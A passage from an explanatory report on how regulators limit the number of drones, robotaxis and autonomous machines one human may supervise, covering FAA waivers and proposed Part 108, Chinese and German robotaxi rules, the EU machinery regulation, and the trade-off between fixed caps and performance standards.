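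A shared failure is a danger at any distance, and the limit of one drone per pilot doesn't remove it. If 30 pilots standing in one field each flew a drone through the same mobile network and the network failed, all 30 would lose contact with their drones while complying with section 107.35. A pilot who was looking at a phone instead of the drone would also comply with that section.

The limit of one drone per pilot does guarantee that pilots don't have to divide their attention between drones, but it is expensive. A company that wants 30 drones in the air has to pay 30 pilots, even if the drones need a person's help only once a day.

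### Waivers for six drones, for 30 and for hundreds

The FAA can waive the limit for a company that shows it can safely fly several drones per pilot. The agency said in 2016 that it would learn from these flights before writing a more general rule. Each waiver has its own conditions, and under one that the FAA published, breaking any of them is grounds for cancellation. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, holds an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* for section 107.35.

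Percepto (2023), which makes inspection drones, announced a nationwide waiver that lets one pilot operate up to 30 of them at industrial sites such as power and oil facilities. In March 2026, the American drone maker Skydio received approval for one pilot to fly several drones at once, according to DroneXL (2026). Pilots supervise the most drones in light shows, which Rupprecht Law mentions in connection with the waiver. One pilot may launch hundreds of drones that follow a preset program, usually over ground that the organizers have closed to the public.

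The number of drones in a waiver is a poor measure of how demanding or dangerous the work is. Thirty drones is far more than anyone handled well in the maze experiments, and hundreds is more than the swarm trial at Fort Campbell attempted, but the pilot of a light show has almost nothing to do except start it and, if necessary, stop it.

It can also be unclear which drones the number includes. Sunflower Labs, a security company whose drones patrol private property, has a waiver that lets each pilot have six drones in the air at once. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports that this can support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day. The arithmetic is right on average, since 18 drones flying eight hours a day and six flying around the clock both total 144 flight hours.

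However, the drones would have to take turns. If each of the 18 were needed for a third of the day, at random times, more than six would be needed at once about 39 percent of the time. A storm that set off alarms at many properties together would make the shortage worse. The waiver keeps the pilot from being overloaded by requiring the extra drones to stay on the ground, so some customers would not get a flight when they need one.

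Waivers can become so common that they work like a general rule. DroneXL reports that in 2020 the police in Chula Vista, California, obtained the first waiver of one kind for flying drones out of the pilot's sight. More than 600 agencies flew under the same approval model before the FAA retired it in 2024. Separate waivers also add paperwork. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator managing 20 of them for inspection flights.

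### What Part 108 would put in place of the number

On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would let drones routinely fly beyond their pilots' sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that having to keep a drone in view is a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

Part 108 is not yet law. An executive order required a final version by early April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), but the FAA missed that date. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10. Congress had set a deadline of December 7. The final text may differ from the proposal, since the FAA reopened public comment in January 2026 on when manned aircraft should give way to drones.

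The proposal replaces the pilot with a flight coordinator, who oversees the drones and intervenes if necessary, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot certificate. The company would take over the main responsibility. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL (2025), explains the change by saying that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe.

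The proposed rule itself sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarizes section 108.210(b) as forbidding a company to assign coordinators more drones than they can manage safely "under normal and emergency conditions." According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators in their manuals, and the FAA would evaluate case by case any plan to fly several drones.

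The words "and emergency" could be the most important in that section. If each drone needs a minute of attention an hour, one coordinator could run 60 of them by the fan-out formula. But if a storm forced the coordinator to choose a landing place for every drone within two minutes, and each choice took 30 seconds, the same person could manage only four. A company that tests its coordinators in good weather and one that tests them in a storm could both say they had measured how many drones one person can safely supervise.

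A company could raise the emergency figure by giving the coordinator one command that sends every drone to a landing place chosen in advance. Like the group commands at Fort Campbell, this takes as long for 60 drones as for four. But the drones must be able to land themselves, and the proposal gives the coordinator few other options if they can't. DLA Piper (2025), summarizing the public comments, reports that industry groups objected to the emphasis on simple interfaces and the prohibition on manual control. Murphy's advice that an operator should always be able to drive the robot by hand supports their objection, but a coordinator with ten drones who flies one by hand stops watching the other nine.

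Letting the manufacturer state the ratio makes sense because it knows the drone and the controls best. But a manufacturer can sell more drones by stating a high ratio, and the maze experiments showed that fan-out also depends on the surroundings, which the manufacturer doesn't control. An FAA test-site report outlines a better method, which is to analyze the crew's tasks, work out a ratio from that analysis, and check it in simulations and test flights. The check is essential because Crandall and Cummings found that people change how they work when they get more robots, which made predictions from small teams unreliable.

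The proposal does set fixed limits on the number of drones a company may have active under an ordinary permit. The table gives the limits that DLA Piper lists.

| Type of permit | Most active drones | Heaviest drone |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb |
| Civic work under a government contract | 25 | 110 lb |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb |
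| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb |
| Flight tests | no limit | 1,320 lb |

These limits keep a company's mistakes from affecting too many drones before the FAA has reviewed the company closely. The permits also restrict how densely populated the area below may be. A delivery company that has more than 100 drones or wants to fly over the densest areas needs a certificate instead, which requires a longer review and a formal system for managing safety. The 100-drone limit applies to the whole company, so only the judgment about what is safe prevents one coordinator from supervising all 100.

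Companies would have to record the time and duration of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it, so inspectors could count how many flights one coordinator actually had at once. After a crash, that record would be more useful than a ratio in a manual.

### One remote operator for three robotaxis in China

China's rules on robotaxis began with one person per car and have become looser. According to TechNode (2022), a national draft in August 2022 required a human operator in cars at automation levels 3 and 4. Level 4 covers cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The draft allowed the operator to be elsewhere only at level 5, which is full automation.

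Guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety operators inside a designated area if the city government agrees, with at least one operator for every three cars. Commercial robotaxis are usually classed as level 4, one level below full automation, so the guidelines left much for cities to decide.

Beijing's 2024 draft called for a driver or safety officer either in the car or able to step in remotely, according to The Star's *Beijing legislates for robotaxis as backlash against them climbs* (2024). Wuhan's regulations took effect in March 2025 and Beijing's in April, as Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) had reported they would. In May 2026, Shenzhen revised its own regulations, the oldest local law of this kind in China. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) gives the new version's effective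 date as July 1, three months after the mass breakdown in Wuhan.

A minimum ratio is easy to check only if the rule specifies whom and what to count. A company with 300 cars and 100 trained operators on its payroll employs one operator for every three cars, but only about 24 of them are on duty at any moment, or one for every 12 or 13 cars. This is because keeping one position filled around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The company could also meet the ratio with people who have other duties, or by putting three cars on each screen with nobody watching.

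Waymo's figures give some idea of what such a ratio would cost. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. One for every three cars would have required 1,000. At the $15 an hour used in the Seoul example, the additional 930 positions would cost about $120 million a year, or almost 60 cents for every mile the fleet drove. If the rule counted only moving cars, Waymo would need about 530 assistants on duty, and the extra cost would be about half as much.

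For that money, the company would get a lot of spare capacity. If an answer takes 20 seconds, 1,000 assistants can give 3,000 answers a minute, so every car in the fleet could ask a question once a minute without a queue. A jam like the one in San Francisco would be very unlikely. More assistants would not prevent a wrong answer like the one in Austin, where the assistant replied to a single car. They also would not help in a failure like Wuhan's if, as Zhu Xichan suspected, the cars had lost their connection. A staffing ratio mainly protects against queues, and employing 1,000 assistants is a very expensive way to do that. Waymo has tried to avoid queues by having its cars ask fewer questions.

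### German supervisors who approve maneuvers

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless car to have *technical supervision*, which section 1d defines as a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve certain maneuvers. The person doesn't have to watch the car. Section 1e requires the car to be able to drive within its approved area without constant monitoring.

Approval becomes necessary when the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The steps are roughly these:

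1. The car puts itself into the minimal risk condition, which the act defines as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. It proposes a maneuver to the supervisor, such as crossing the line, and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the maneuver if the data allow a judgment and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
4. The car carries it out, but has to refuse a maneuver that would endanger people.

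The supervisor must also switch off automated driving without delay when the system signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers when the car has stopped in its minimal risk condition. If the radio link fails, the car must enter that condition by itself too.

This controls authority more precisely than a ratio does. The car can't set aside a traffic rule without a person's approval, and the person can't force it to do something it detects as dangerous. But the procedure begins only if the car detects that it would be breaking a rule. In Austin, once the assistant had told Waymo's car that the school bus had no active signals, the car had no basis for classifying driving on as illegal, so it would not have triggered the German approval step.

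The act doesn't specify how many cars one person may supervise. A company could assign 50 cars to one supervisor and still follow the procedure for each, while cars waited longer beside blocked lanes. The company would risk breaching the duties to act without delay, but a court would have to decide how much delay was too much. With so many cars to handle, the supervisor could also approve every proposal after a glance.

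Germany tried to make up for this partly by requiring qualifications. Its 2022 ordinance implementing the act required a technical qualification in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering, training on the vehicle, and a driver's license. An engineer may better understand why a car has stopped, but it's less clear that a degree helps anyone notice a child standing behind a bus. Highly qualified staff also cost more, which gives companies more reason to put more cars under each supervisor where the law sets no ratio.

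### A machine that can't run unsupervised

The European Union's machinery regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, covers autonomous machines such as farm robots and warehouse vehicles, but not ordinary cars approved for the road. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a *supervisory function*, which lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts from the machine and give it a few orders.

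The regulation allows the supervisor to give only simple orders: to stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may give them only while the machine's protective devices are on and its work area is visible, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This function can't be used for driving, so a remote operator can't use it to drive the robot into someone. Like a Simplex monitor, the restriction limits what an untrusted source of commands can do, and here that source is the remote operator. It also means that someone may have to walk out to a stuck robot, which takes little effort in a warehouse but more on a large farm at night.

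These requirements apply to the manufacturer, who must build the supervision function before selling the machine. They don't specify how many people the owner must have using it. A factory could buy 40 compliant robots and leave the supervision screen running in an empty office, and the machines would still meet every design requirement, although the factory might be breaking workplace safety law. The regulation does require alerts about dangerous situations, which make an empty office less likely to go unnoticed, but these alerts depend on the machine recognizing the danger.

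### Hours, licenses and time limits for answering

Other rules cover operators' qualifications and working hours rather than how many robots they may supervise. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required remote operators to hold the right class of driver's license. According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would require flight coordinators to have a security check and five hours of experience with the make and model of drone. They could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest in every 24.

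Some of these requirements are less strict than they seem. A 14-hour day is longer than the 12-hour shifts of Aurora's assistants, which are the longest that any company reported to Senator Markey. Five hours of experience is enough to learn the controls, but if emergencies happen once a month, a company could meet the requirement without finding out how its staff handle one. Five hours in a simulator with a planned series of failures would probably teach a coordinator more.

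Rules on where assistants work, or which country issued their licenses, are even less closely related to safety. Half of Waymo's assistants in February were in the Philippines, so a requirement for American licenses could have left the company without half its assistants until it hired replacements. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. An American license does show relevant knowledge of American traffic law, but Waymo could test that knowledge directly. There may be good reasons to keep the work in the country, such as security or jobs, and lawmakers who are acting for those reasons should state them.

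The California rule on first responders is more useful, because emergency dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. It should also be fairly cheap to follow, since a small separate team could have answered most of the dispatchers' 31 calls promptly. But a call center could meet the 30-second deadline with staff who answer quickly but have no power to move a car. A fire crew needs the car out of the way, so it would be better to measure the time until the car moves.

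Reporting rules can show regulators whether these limits work. Part 107 already requires pilots to report serious injuries and some kinds of property damage within ten days, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Part 108 would require companies to report more kinds of events, including lost communications, loss of control, unplanned landings and any damage above $500, according to the FAA. A lost link is a warning even when nobody is hurt, and lost links are much more common than injuries, so regulators would have more incidents to learn from.

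Robotaxi companies have voluntarily disclosed little, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. California's utilities commission got more from Waymo, which eventually reported the number of stops during the blackout in a public filing.

A disclosure law would have to define its terms carefully, or companies would choose the definitions that suit them. The average wait would be a poor measure because it can hide long delays. If 99 percent of requests get an answer in five seconds and the rest wait ten minutes, the average is only 11 seconds. A regulator would learn more from the longest waits, the number of robots stuck in the road, and the share of answers that were wrong. Companies probably record most of this already, so collecting it would be cheap, but they would lose secrecy and perhaps some customers.

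### Choosing between a cap and a performance standard

An inspector can check compliance with a fixed cap in minutes by seeing who is on duty and counting the robots. Nobody has to settle what "safely" means, and a company can't use its own unpublished tests to justify a higher number. The cap also keeps a company from assigning more robots to each supervisor whenever a competitor does. One drone per pilot was a reasonable starting point in 2016, when the FAA had no data.

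No single cap suits every robot. In Seoul, one operator supervises more than 20 delivery robots, but only three or four are moving at a time, and a stopped one can usually wait. A cap of three would raise the cost of supervision to about $12 a delivery in the earlier example, probably without preventing many injuries. For robots that each need a person to approve every street crossing, three might be too many. A cap also stays the same however much a company improves its robots, so the company has less reason to spend money on making them easier to supervise.

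A performance standard, such as the one proposed for Part 108, lets the number of robots per supervisor vary with the robot, the controls and the place, but it is much harder to verify than a fixed limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that serious failures happen on fewer than 1 flight in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 flights without one. At 1,000 flights a day, that takes 300 days, during which the public bears the risk. The regulator also has to understand the evidence, and the people who understand it best usually work for the company. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and manned aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions. An agency with such gaps may struggle to judge hundreds of separate claims about safe workloads.

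The FAA's waivers already combine the two approaches, in some ways better than the rule that is supposed to replace most of them. Everyone starts with a low limit. A company that wants a higher one has to justify it, and can lose the waiver if it breaks the conditions. The drawback is that deciding each case separately takes a lot of work. The FAA could reduce that work by publishing a standard test for anyone who wants to exceed the default. One coordinator would run the full number of drones while several lost their links at once and the weather worsened. The FAA would measure how long each drone waited for help and count how many landed where they shouldn't.

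Any number approved this way should expire when the company changes the robots, the software or the area. In Crandall and Cummings's experiments, a more sensitive mouse wheel was enough to make the predictions wrong. A company that updates its software every few weeks would find it impractical to repeat the whole test each time, so the regulator would need to say which changes require it. A move from farmland to a city plainly would, but a new color on the coordinator's map probably wouldn't unless the coordinator used the old one to tell which drones had stopped.
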